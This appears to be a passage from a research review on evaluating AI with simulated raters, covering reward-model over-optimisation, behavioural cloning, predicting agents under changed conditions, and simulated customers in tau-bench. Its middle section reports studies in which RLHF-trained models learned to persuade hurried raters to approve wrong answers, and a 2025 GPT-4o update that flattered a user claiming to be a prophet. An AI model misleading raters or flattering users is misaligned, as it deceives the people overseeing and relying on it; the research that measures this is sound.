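They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the peak gold score closely followed the square root of ln M, even when they added noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, plain ln M fitted about equally well. According to the formula, going from 500 comparisons to 250,000 raises the largest possible gain by only about 40%. The formula also implies that developers should let a chatbot move further from the original only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, or they risk over-optimising.

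Some developers train a chatbot directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with the language model GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

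All of these studies measure the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. Gao and colleagues point out a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. Their design cannot measure this gap because it treats the gold model as right by definition. If the gold model scores flattery highly, then flattery counts as an improvement. Aouad and colleagues also leave tests with human preferences to future work.

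### Simulated raters with flaws

Researchers have tried to make simulated raters more realistic by giving them human weaknesses. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built six simulated raters to compare short stretches of a simulated robot's behaviour. One always picked the stretch with more true reward, one chose according to the Boltzmann formula, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Of the other three, one skipped pairs in which neither stretch was good, one declared a tie when the two were close, and one gave more weight to the end of each stretch.

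Two leading algorithms did fairly well with the perfect teacher and with the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties, but they often did badly when the teacher could give wrong answers. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than the perfect one. Researchers who used only a perfect teacher would have missed both results.

All six simulated teachers judged by some form of partial return, although regret predicted people's choices better in the delivery game. None responded to pay or effort. A simulated rater can only reveal problems caused by the flaws its designers included.

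AlpacaFarm provides a more direct check, because Dubois and colleagues ran the same training methods with simulated raters and with real people. The simulated raters were language models and cost $6 per 1,000 comparisons, about a fiftieth of the price of human raters. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did.

However, with human raters, the chatbots' answers improved for a while as optimisation continued and then got worse, a decline that never appeared with the single GPT-4 rater. A researcher who relied on the GPT-4 rater would have trained for too long. They would also have concluded that picking the best of 1,024 answers was much better than reinforcement learning, when reinforcement learning did better with human raters.

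Dubois and colleagues had to make their simulated raters less consistent to reproduce the decline. They created 13 raters from different models and prompts, and reversed 25% of the answers at random. They suggest that human inconsistency leads to over-optimisation by making the reward model worse. Their results support this, since the random reversals alone seemed to be enough to cause over-optimisation, though it was strongest when they also used the 13 different raters.

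Agreement with people was therefore a poor guide to whether a simulated rater would reproduce the results of human feedback. The single GPT-4 rater agreed with people more often than the noisy group did, but only the noisy group reproduced the problem seen with human feedback.

The noisy group was worse for training a chatbot that people would actually use. Dubois and colleagues asked people to compare each trained chatbot with the same older model:

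| Source of the comparisons used in training | How often people preferred the chatbot |
|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 44% |
| 13 varied raters with random reversals | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 rater | 50% |
| Human raters | 55% |

A developer may therefore need one simulated rater to forecast what human feedback will do and a different one to replace it.

The 13 varied simulated raters also ranked methods well. When Dubois and colleagues ranked 11 systems, the simulated ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from human feedback. That is useful for deciding which method to develop, but it does not establish that either set of raters was right, because raters who share a bias will agree with each other about it. Both sets preferred longer answers, and the average answer grew from 278 characters to 570 when the reward model picked the best of 16. The human raters were also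 an unusual group, because the researchers kept only the 16 candidates who agreed with the researchers' own judgments more than 70% of the time.

### Real raters who approved wrong answers

Even human approval can be a misleading test. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two tasks with known right answers. A language model answered questions about long texts, arguing for its answers, and wrote short programs. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, with the text in front of them. Ten students who could program had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests.

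Training with human feedback, or with a reward designed to imitate it, made the answers more convincing but hardly more correct:

| Task and reward used in training | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
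| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters put in as much effort after the models were trained as before. The readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used their full three minutes whether the model was trained or not. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the trained models were better at inventing or selecting evidence and at keeping a false argument consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests that people wrote.

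A flawless simulated rater would approve every correct answer and no wrong ones. If Wen and colleagues had used one, its approval rate would have barely changed, because the share of correct answers barely changed. They would have learned that the training had achieved little, but not that people believed the answers had improved, or that people had become worse at spotting mistakes.

The researchers would have missed even more if they had also used a flawless rater for training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. Someone who developed a training method with such a rater would see it work well, and could then release a chatbot trained on the judgments of hurried people, who rate a convincing mistake as highly as a right answer.

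It is unclear how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the texts to about a tenth of their average length before passing them to the model. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened texts no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the text. The trained model therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

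Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they kept the newer model and took the full text away again, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward model's score rose. The missing text clearly prevented the model from learning to be right, but the original decline in accuracy seems to have also depended on the older model or its prompts. The researchers did not rerun the other two experiments or the study with human raters.

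Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check everything. But their paper doesn't mention this, and a developer who wants correct answers would normally show the reward model the text. The study is therefore weak evidence about how often standard training teaches a chatbot to mislead people, though it is better evidence about what can happen when a reward model scores answers without the text needed to check them. The people in the study had the full text and still approved more wrong answers in the three minutes they were given.

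Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. Lambert describes a related failure from April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. When one user said they felt like a god and a prophet, it encouraged them. Lambert explains that such behaviour can arise when the preference data give too much weight to supportiveness and too little to accuracy.

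Developers can look for this problem by having two groups judge the same chatbot answers. One group should work under the same conditions as the original raters, while the other should have the source material, no time limit and enough expertise to tell when an answer is wrong. If the first group's approval rises during training and the second group's does not, the chatbot is learning to satisfy raters without becoming more useful. The second group can be small because it only has to check a random sample.

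## Can a copy of past behaviour predict what an agent will do in new conditions?

Researchers who only want to predict or reproduce what an agent does can try to avoid the question of what it wants. In behavioural cloning, they record a demonstrator's actions, along with the situation before each one, and train a policy to predict the actions. Inverse reinforcement learning requires a model of how goals produce behaviour, but cloning requires only the record and a loss:

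loss = sum over all recorded steps of ln(1 / probability the policy gave to the recorded action)

This is the logarithmic loss from the sprinkler example, added up over every step. Goals, beliefs and mistakes don't appear in the formula, so nobody has to decide whether a driver who brakes late is careless or in a hurry. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that the same loss is the basis for training language models to predict text.

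### How small errors add up

A clone acts on its predictions, so they affect the situations it meets next, contrary to a standard assumption in machine learning. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the clone's errors can therefore compound.

Suppose a cloned driver makes a mistake on 1% of steps in the situations the human driver recorded. If it stayed in those situations, it would average one mistake per 100 steps. But the human always kept to the middle of the lane, so the record contains no examples of how to get back there. If the clone's first mistake takes the car onto the verge, it may do the wrong thing at every step from then on. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 63%, and if every step after the first mistake is also wrong, about 37 steps go wrong on average.

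Ross and Bagnell's general limit is higher still. If a step can cost at most 1 point, then

extra cost of using the clone ≤ T² × ε

where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate in the demonstrator's situations. The clone has T chances to slip, and each slip can spoil up to T steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, the limit is 100, which allows every step to go wrong. If each slip spoiled only one step, the limit would be T × ε, or 1.

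Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The clone drives, the human says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the researchers add these answers to the data and retrain the clone. After several rounds, the data include situations on the verge. The limit is then roughly u × T × ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the clone itself reaches, and u is the most harm that one wrong action can cause if the human takes over afterwards. u is about 1 if the human could steer straight back, but it could be 100 if the car has gone over a cliff, in which case the guarantee is no better than before.

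### When the length of the task stops mattering

Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss can do much better than the older limit suggests. With an error rate of 1% per step, the mistakes may be spread evenly, so that 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one, or they may all fall in the 1% of runs that go wrong from the start. In the second case, the clone loses at most 0.01 × 100 = 1 point on average.

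The logarithmic loss helps because adding up logarithms over a run gives the logarithm of the whole run's probability, so training fits whole runs. With enough demonstrations, this limits the share of runs in which the clone and the demonstrator ever disagree. They pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so this share is the same whichever of them is in control.

For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

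shortfall in total reward ≤ 8 × R × ln(2N / δ) / n

Here R is the most reward a run can earn, N is the number of policies that training can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. With 1,000 policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 8.5% of R at 95% confidence, however many steps a run takes. If every step can earn a point, R grows in proportion to the length of the run, so the limit on the shortfall does too, rather than growing with the square of the length.

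Researchers tested this by cloning trained AI policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With the same number of demonstrations, the clones did no worse on longer runs, once the researchers had adjusted the reward for length.

The guarantee has conditions that human demonstrators may not meet. One of the available policies must match the demonstrator exactly, so the clone must have access to whatever the demonstrator reacts to. The same rule, or at least the same set of parameters, must cover every step. If the demonstrator sometimes acts differently in the same situation, as most people do, the worst case becomes even worse, because the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the run's length when every step counts. The theorem also covers only the environment in which the demonstrator was recorded.

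### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also predict the demonstrator's actions from the wrong information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a clone that sees the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The clone learns to brake when the light is on. When the clone drives, it never starts braking, because the light only comes on after it has braked.

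This rule can score well in a test. Suppose a recorded drive has 1,000 frames and five stops, each with 40 frames of braking. The rule is wrong on the first frame of each stop, when the driver brakes but the light is still off, and on the first frame after each stop, when the light is still on. That makes 10 errors, so the rule is 99% accurate, and it would score about as well on any other recording of the same driver.

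De Haan and colleagues found this pattern in experiments. They trained clones on several simple control tasks and games, with and without a display of the previous action. The clones with the display needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the clones with the display predicted held-out actions better than the others but scored fewer points.

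De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by other researchers with cars in a realistic video game. A clone that was given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving with less error than one that was not (0.83 against 0.99). But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the number of collisions varied a lot.

More demonstrations may correct the mistake if the clone can detect the pedestrian or red light that the driver is reacting to, because the frames at the start of each stop are evidence against the wrong rule. They will not help if the driver is reacting to something the clone cannot detect, such as a distant siren. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* treats such a signal as a hidden cause of both the braking and the brake light.

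This 2025 paper also uses the name "latching problem", because the clone latches on to a link between the driver's current action and earlier ones.

As a remedy, De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then experiment to find the right subset, either by asking the demonstrator about selected situations or by testing the resulting policies. In the car example, someone could switch the light on by hand and see that the driver doesn't brake.

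### The Lucas critique and the toll road

Even a clone that copies the demonstrator perfectly, using the right cues, can fail when conditions change, because the demonstrator would then act differently. Economists call this the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new government policy, because people adjust their behaviour to the policy. For example, unemployment may have been low when inflation was high. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms will come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and the pattern may disappear.

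Suppose a driver can take a fast road, which takes 20 minutes and uses $2 of fuel, or a back road, which takes 30 minutes and uses $3 of fuel. Neither road has a toll, and the driver takes the fast one on 1,000 mornings. A clone trained on these choices gives the fast road a probability close to 100%. Someone would make the same prediction whether they assumed that the driver minimises time or that the driver minimises cost.

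Then the city adds a $4 toll to the fast road. A driver who minimises time will pay it, but one who minimises cost will switch, because the fast road now costs $6 and the back road $3. If the clone has no input for tolls, it will keep predicting the fast road, which is correct only if the driver cares enough about time to pay the toll. If it has a toll input that was always zero in training, its response may depend on arbitrary details such as the network's starting values.

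Most drivers care about both time and money. This driver should pay the $3 toll to save 10 minutes if they value their time at more than $18 an hour. Their record fits any value of time from zero upwards.

An analyst could look for a past choice between saving time and saving money. If the driver regularly pays $2 to park five minutes closer to work, their time seems to be worth at least $24 an hour to them, so they will probably pay the toll. This theory of the driver's motives could be wrong, because some people who happily pay for parking resent paying for a road that used to be free.

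### What an observer can rule out after a change

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, works out how much an observer can conclude about an agent's choices in new conditions. They assume the agent has a world model, a set of cause-and-effect rules linking its decisions, other variables and its utility, and makes the decision with the highest expected utility under this model. They also assume the observer can see this utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and has data on the results of every possible decision.

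Another assumption is that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for everything the observer sees after each decision in the original environment. Two grounded agents can still disagree about what would happen in a different environment.

In one example, an AI chooses between treatments A and B. Its utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. In the original data, 40% of patients have a particular blood pressure level. All of these patients do well on A, and half do well on B. The AI then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to that level.

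The data show how the original 40% respond, but not how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. If the AI believes that those 60% would all do well on B and badly on A, it values A at 0.4 and B at 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If it believes the opposite, it values A at 1 and B at 0.2. A's advantage could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose.

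When the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out B in favour of A exactly when

P(that blood pressure and a good outcome on A) + P(that blood pressure and a bad outcome on B) > 1

In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If 80% of patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, the sum would be 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose A. Prediction is therefore easier when the new conditions were already common in the old data. The driver's record contains no toll payments, so both terms would be zero and the observer couldn't rule out either road.

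Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions, which usually widens the range:

| Assumption about the medical AI | Possible advantage of A over B |
|---|---|
| Its beliefs match the original data exactly | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| Its beliefs may differ from the data by up to 0.1 (total variation distance) | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| It has its own measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when the recorded one is | −0.64 to 0.82 |
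| It has its own measure of health, with no known link to the recorded one | −1 to 1 |

Data from several environments can narrow the range of things an AI might do in new conditions, as can knowledge of which variables affect which. But if the AI learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know what the change is, the observer can't rule out any behaviour, however much data they have.

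The ranges do not show which choice is more likely. They allow for strange world models, such as one in which the second drug makes treatment A fail for every patient whose blood pressure it changes. A doctor might reasonably dismiss that model, but on the basis of medical knowledge rather than the AI's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can never establish whether an AI believes its decision is fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group.

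### Cloned people as partners in a game

Researchers also use clones in place of people when they train and test AIs. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) did this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn 20 points for every soup they deliver. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot and wait for it to cook.

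The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train a clone as an AI's practice partner, and the other half to train a second clone, the "proxy human", to stand in for people in tests. They compared the AI that had practised with the first clone to AIs that had practised only with copies of themselves or with a small group of other AIs.

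The AIs that had never practised with a clone did very well with each other and much worse with the proxy human. Some always expected their partner to go round the kitchen in one direction and kept colliding with partners who went the other way. The AI that had practised with a clone did much better with the proxy human.

The researchers then recruited 60 people to play with the AIs. The clone-trained AI scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in the test with the proxy human. That analysis excluded games in which people made no effort to cooperate. When the researchers included them, the advantage over the AI trained with copies of itself fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

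Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap was smaller because people adapt. Some players noticed that an AI always carried soup along the same path, and learned to keep out of its way. The proxy human could not learn during a game, so it made the rigid AIs look worse than they were with people. The clones also sometimes got stuck repeating an action, so the researchers made them move at random whenever that happened.

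Later studies disagreed about whether human data were necessary. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an AI with a varied group of simulated partners, including some from early in their own training to represent less skilled players. Their AI did better than one trained with a human clone. But Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, got a different result when they had 80 people play with several AIs in two difficult kitchens:

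| AI's practice partners | Average score with people, first kitchen | Average score with people, second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues' simulated group | 26 | 34 |
| A more varied simulated group | 76 | 64 |
| Human clone | 54 | 85 |
| Many styles of play, learned from simulated and human games | 91 | 93 |

The human clone was a worse practice partner than the more varied group in the first kitchen but a better one in the second, where players could choose between two kinds of soup. Liang and colleagues took a model that can generate many styles of play, adjusted it towards human play, and used it to generate practice partners for the AI in the last row. That AI scored highest in both kitchens, though its lead over the clone-trained AI in the second could easily be due to chance.

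Liang and colleagues also found that a test with a clone can miss a large difference in how well AIs play with people. When they tested these two AIs with a cloned partner, the AI that had practised with many styles scored no better than the clone-trained AI. With people in the first kitchen, it scored 91 and the clone-trained AI scored 54. The researchers explain that an AI trained with one clone can learn to exploit habits that another clone shares but real people don't. They therefore relied on real players to judge AIs trained with human data. Some researchers still test AIs with clones, for example in *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025).

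### When a copy is the better choice

A copy of people's behaviour can easily predict their actions better than a theory of what they want. Carroll and colleagues tried to predict people's moves using the policies of AIs that had practised only with copies of themselves. These policies in effect assumed a partner who played as the AIs did, and they predicted people's moves poorly. Clones trained to imitate human play predicted the moves fairly well, even though their training data came from games between two people and the test games paired a person with an AI.

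Cloning also reproduces regular mistakes without anyone having to identify them as mistakes. A clone trained on enough of Alice's walks would predict that she often ends up in the donut shop when her route passes it, whether she wanted a donut all along or gave in to temptation. An analyst who inferred her preferences using the wrong discount factor could seriously misjudge what she wants, but the clone would still predict her walks correctly as long as the streets and shops stayed the same.

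Researchers who expect conditions to change can try to record the agent's behaviour under the new conditions first. The city could charge the $4 toll on randomly chosen mornings for a few weeks and see which road the driver takes. A clone trained on those mornings could learn the driver's response without any theory of how they value time. The random choice matters because, if the city charged only on busy mornings, the clone might attribute the effect of traffic to the toll. A short trial could still miss slower responses, such as changing working hours to avoid the toll.

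## Do simulated users show how an AI will do with real people?

The Overcooked researchers tested their AIs with a clone trained on recorded games. Developers of customer-service agents more often write down what a customer wants and have a language model play the customer.

A widely used test of this kind, tau-bench, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each comes with a written goal, a database of orders or flights, and a set of company policies. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no keyboard is clicky, full-size and backlit, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. Only the simulator is given this goal, so the AI has to ask what the customer wants. The AI can read or change the database with commands called tools. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether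 the database matches the one correct result and whether the AI gave the customer all the information the task required. The AI scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

A real customer has money at stake, runs out of patience, and may not know their order number or what the company allows. The simulator loses nothing if the wrong thermostat arrives or the conversation runs ten messages longer, and it has the whole goal in writing. If incentives come from a goal and a situation, the simulator has a description of the customer's goal but isn't in the situation.

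### The same test with real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 tasks with people in place of the simulator. Their 451 participants, all living in the US, received the written goals and played the customer. Three separate groups each covered every task, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same AI, which ran on GPT-5.2.

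The AI succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Its success rate was lower with four models that other researchers had trained specially to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task.

The simulators were too cooperative. About 29% of people's messages had fewer than three words, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Simulators also tended to disclose information early. One person who wanted to return an air purifier typed only a name and ZIP code when asked, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns.

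People also reacted more sharply to mistakes than simulated users did. When the AI pulled up the wrong flight booking, one participant repeated that it was wrong. In the same task, when the AI told GPT-4o that a booking was for a different trip, GPT-4o apologised and asked it to add three bags to that booking anyway.

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues built an index from 0 to 100 with six equally weighted parts. Four of them cover communication style, information sharing, clarification and reactions to errors. Each of these averages several measures, scored as follows:

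score = 100 × 2 × (smaller of the two rates) / (simulator's rate + people's rate)

GPT-4o's politeness therefore scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, and its use of very short messages scores about 7. The fifth part measures how closely the AI's success rates with the simulator match its rates with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely the model's survey ratings of the AI match people's.

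The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0 across the six parts, with scores ranging from 45.1 to 87.8. When the researchers compared the groups of people with one another, the average was 92.9. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better simulators.

The index is less useful to a developer who only wants to predict success rates. GPT-5.1 scored 70.9 and MiniMax-M2.5 scored 67.4, but the success rates with GPT-5.1 were off by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 9 for MiniMax-M2.5.

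### Ratings, rewards and satisfied customers

Participants also filled in a survey after each conversation. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it gave higher ratings than they did on almost everything except whether the AI had completed the task. It overrated how human the AI seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%. A developer who relied on these ratings would think customers were happier than they were.

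The automatic reward had little connection with people's judgments either. Participants thought the AI had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that scored 1. Their ratings of efficiency and overall quality were almost the same for conversations that scored 0 and those that scored 1.

Zhou and colleagues rightly conclude that the reward leaves out much of what users care about, but it can also detect errors that users miss. A customer may leave happy without knowing that the refund went to the wrong card. An AI that correctly refuses a forbidden refund can also score 1 even though the customer gets nothing. Of the conversations in which participants reported that company policy had blocked their request, 81% scored 1. A company needs both measures to know whether its AI made the right changes and whether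 the customer would come back.

### Errors that cancel in the average

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also used tau-bench, with an AI running on GPT-4o. They first changed only the model that played the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the AI succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer could mistake this 9-point gap for a real improvement in the AI.

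They then recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. To choose tasks, they ran each one five times with GPT-4o as the customer and picked three at each success level, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. The AI's average success with the simulator on these 18 tasks was therefore 50%.

With US participants it was 45.2%, which looks like a fairly small error. But the simulator was too pessimistic about some tasks and too optimistic about others. The AI had always failed the hardest tasks with the simulator, yet it succeeded on 30.8% of them with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it managed only 39.0% with people. To stop such errors from cancelling, the researchers calculated

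calibration error = sum over difficulty levels of (share of conversations at that level × absolute gap between the two success rates)

For US participants, this came to 15.1 points. It differed between groups:

| Participants | AI's success with them | Calibration error of the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
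| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulator's average was almost exactly right, but its typical error was 11.7 points. The AI did significantly worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. All speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black and all speakers of Standard American English were white, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between countries were not significant.

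Some of the calibration error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. If the AI always failed a task with the simulator, it could not do worse with people. An AI with a 20% chance of succeeding at a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so the AI probably failed some of the "hardest" tasks every time by chance. Even a perfect simulator would have shown some error on this measure.

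### Where the two studies agree and differ

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to people | 165 retail and airline tasks | 18 retail tasks |
| Model behind the AI | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Success with US participants | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| Error in success rates | Mostly too high | Too high or too low, depending on the task |
| Length of simulated messages | Much longer than people's | About the same as people's |
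| Politeness of simulated users | Much higher than people's | About twice as high as people's |

The two success rates aren't comparable, because the studies used different AIs and tasks. Both studies found that simulators were too polite and that the choice of simulator changed the result. They disagree about whether simulators generally make an AI look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues have the stronger evidence, since they tested far more simulators and tasks. But Seshadri and colleagues show that a simulator that is right on average can still be wrong about particular tasks and groups of people.

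Seshadri and colleagues also examined who caused the failures in 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real people. With simulated users, the AI caused 48.9% of the failures and the user caused 40.0%. With real people, the AI caused 24.5% and the user caused 62.2%. A team that studied only simulated failures might work on how the AI handles tools when customers need the AI to notice misunderstandings.

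The people in both studies were also playing a part, and wanted nothing from the shop. The studies can therefore show the effects of human habits and limited patience, but not of having a stake in the outcome. A participant can misread the instructions and ask for the wrong keyboard, which counts as a failure caused by the user. A real customer might forget a detail, but is less likely to be wrong about which keyboard they want. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which participants had not followed the instructions well. This probably raised the success rate with people, because it removed some of the confused users who would be hardest for an AI to help.

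### Changing the treatment can change the simulated person

Developers often use simulated users to compare two versions of an AI. This resembles a randomised experiment, with the apparent advantage that the same simulated person can try both versions. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the simulated person may not stay the same when the AI version changes.

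In one example, a language model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other keeps it general. The prompt doesn't specify how fit the man is, so the model infers this from the conversation. In its training text, people who discuss exercise in technical terms are more often serious athletes, so the model may play an athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second.

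Let x stand for a kind of person who fits the description. In a real experiment, random assignment ensures that both coaches meet the same mix of people:

average rating = sum over x of P(x given the description) × x's rating of the coach

In the simulation, the mix also depends on the coach:

average rating = sum over x of P(x given the description and the coach) × x's rating of the coach

Suppose athletes rate both coaches 3 out of 5 and inactive men rate both 4, so nobody prefers either coach. If the model plays an athlete 80% of the time with the technical coach, that coach's average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. If it plays an athlete 20% of the time with the other coach, that coach's average is 3.8, so the developer sees a 0.6-point advantage that comes only from the different mix of simulated users.

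Lin and colleagues detect this drift with what epidemiologists call a negative control, a question whose answer the treatment could not have changed. For example, a conversation with a health coach can't change whether a man played competitive sport at school. If 80% of the simulated men say yes after one coach and 20% after the other, the two coaches were tested on different people. The researchers measure the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares giving each answer. In this example it is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6. Without drift it should be close to zero, though small samples will always produce some difference by chance.

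They tried this with several language models in two settings. In one, simulated people read a leading statement before answering a political survey question. In the other, they talked to an AI that had instructions to be positive or negative about a particular book or film. The researchers then asked about things like race, citizenship and political party, each in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer could not influence another. Most models gave substantially different answers depending on the treatment, although two drifted very little in the film setting.

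To reduce the drift, the researchers propose describing the simulated user in more detail. They ask the simulated user about another trait after each treatment, pick one of the answers at random, add it to the description for both treatments, and start again. This often helped, and questions closely related to the treatment helped most. Adding general facts such as income and education sometimes made the drift worse. The estimated effect of the treatment changed over the first few rounds and then settled.

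A settled estimate may still be wrong, because the study had no human participants to compare it with. The test result also depends on which question is asked. The two health coaches could pass a test about citizenship even if the model simulated athletes for one coach and inactive men for the other.

Comparisons on tau-bench can have the same problem. The written goal specifies what the customer wants to buy but usually not how patient or careful they are. If a curt AI leads the model playing the customer to act more experienced, the AI may score higher because of the customer's skill.

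### Making simulators more realistic

Developers can tell a model to behave differently, but the effects are hard to predict. When Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to limit its politeness, the calibration error fell by about 5 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by about 2 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya.

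Emotional instructions can also produce caricatures. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3 70B added stage directions about sobbing when told the customer was extremely distraught, while GPT-4o just wrote that it was really upset. When the researchers removed emotional instructions from tau-bench, the average success rate on retail tasks rose from 61.4% to 68.4%.

Zhu and colleagues replaced these instructions with profiles of real people, 7,275 in all, which they extracted from about 14,000 conversations with a chatbot. Each profile lists habits, such as leaving out full stops or asking for more examples, usually with quotations from the person's messages. The researchers then simulated 600 of the conversations with and without a profile, and GPT-4o judged whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects. The match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%.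 Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time either way, so the average for the other four rose from about 7% to 33%, which is a big improvement but means that simulated users still usually didn't match in those respects.

On tau-bench, adding these profiles lowered the AI's success by about 3 points on average, though the change ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, depending on the simulator and the type of task. Some failures exposed real weaknesses in the AI, as when a customer with a terse profile didn't say which bookings to cancel and the AI cancelled four instead of two. Others came from simulator errors. One customer was supposed to insist on a refund and never agree to cancel, but a hesitant, agreeable profile led the simulator to accept a cancellation straight away.

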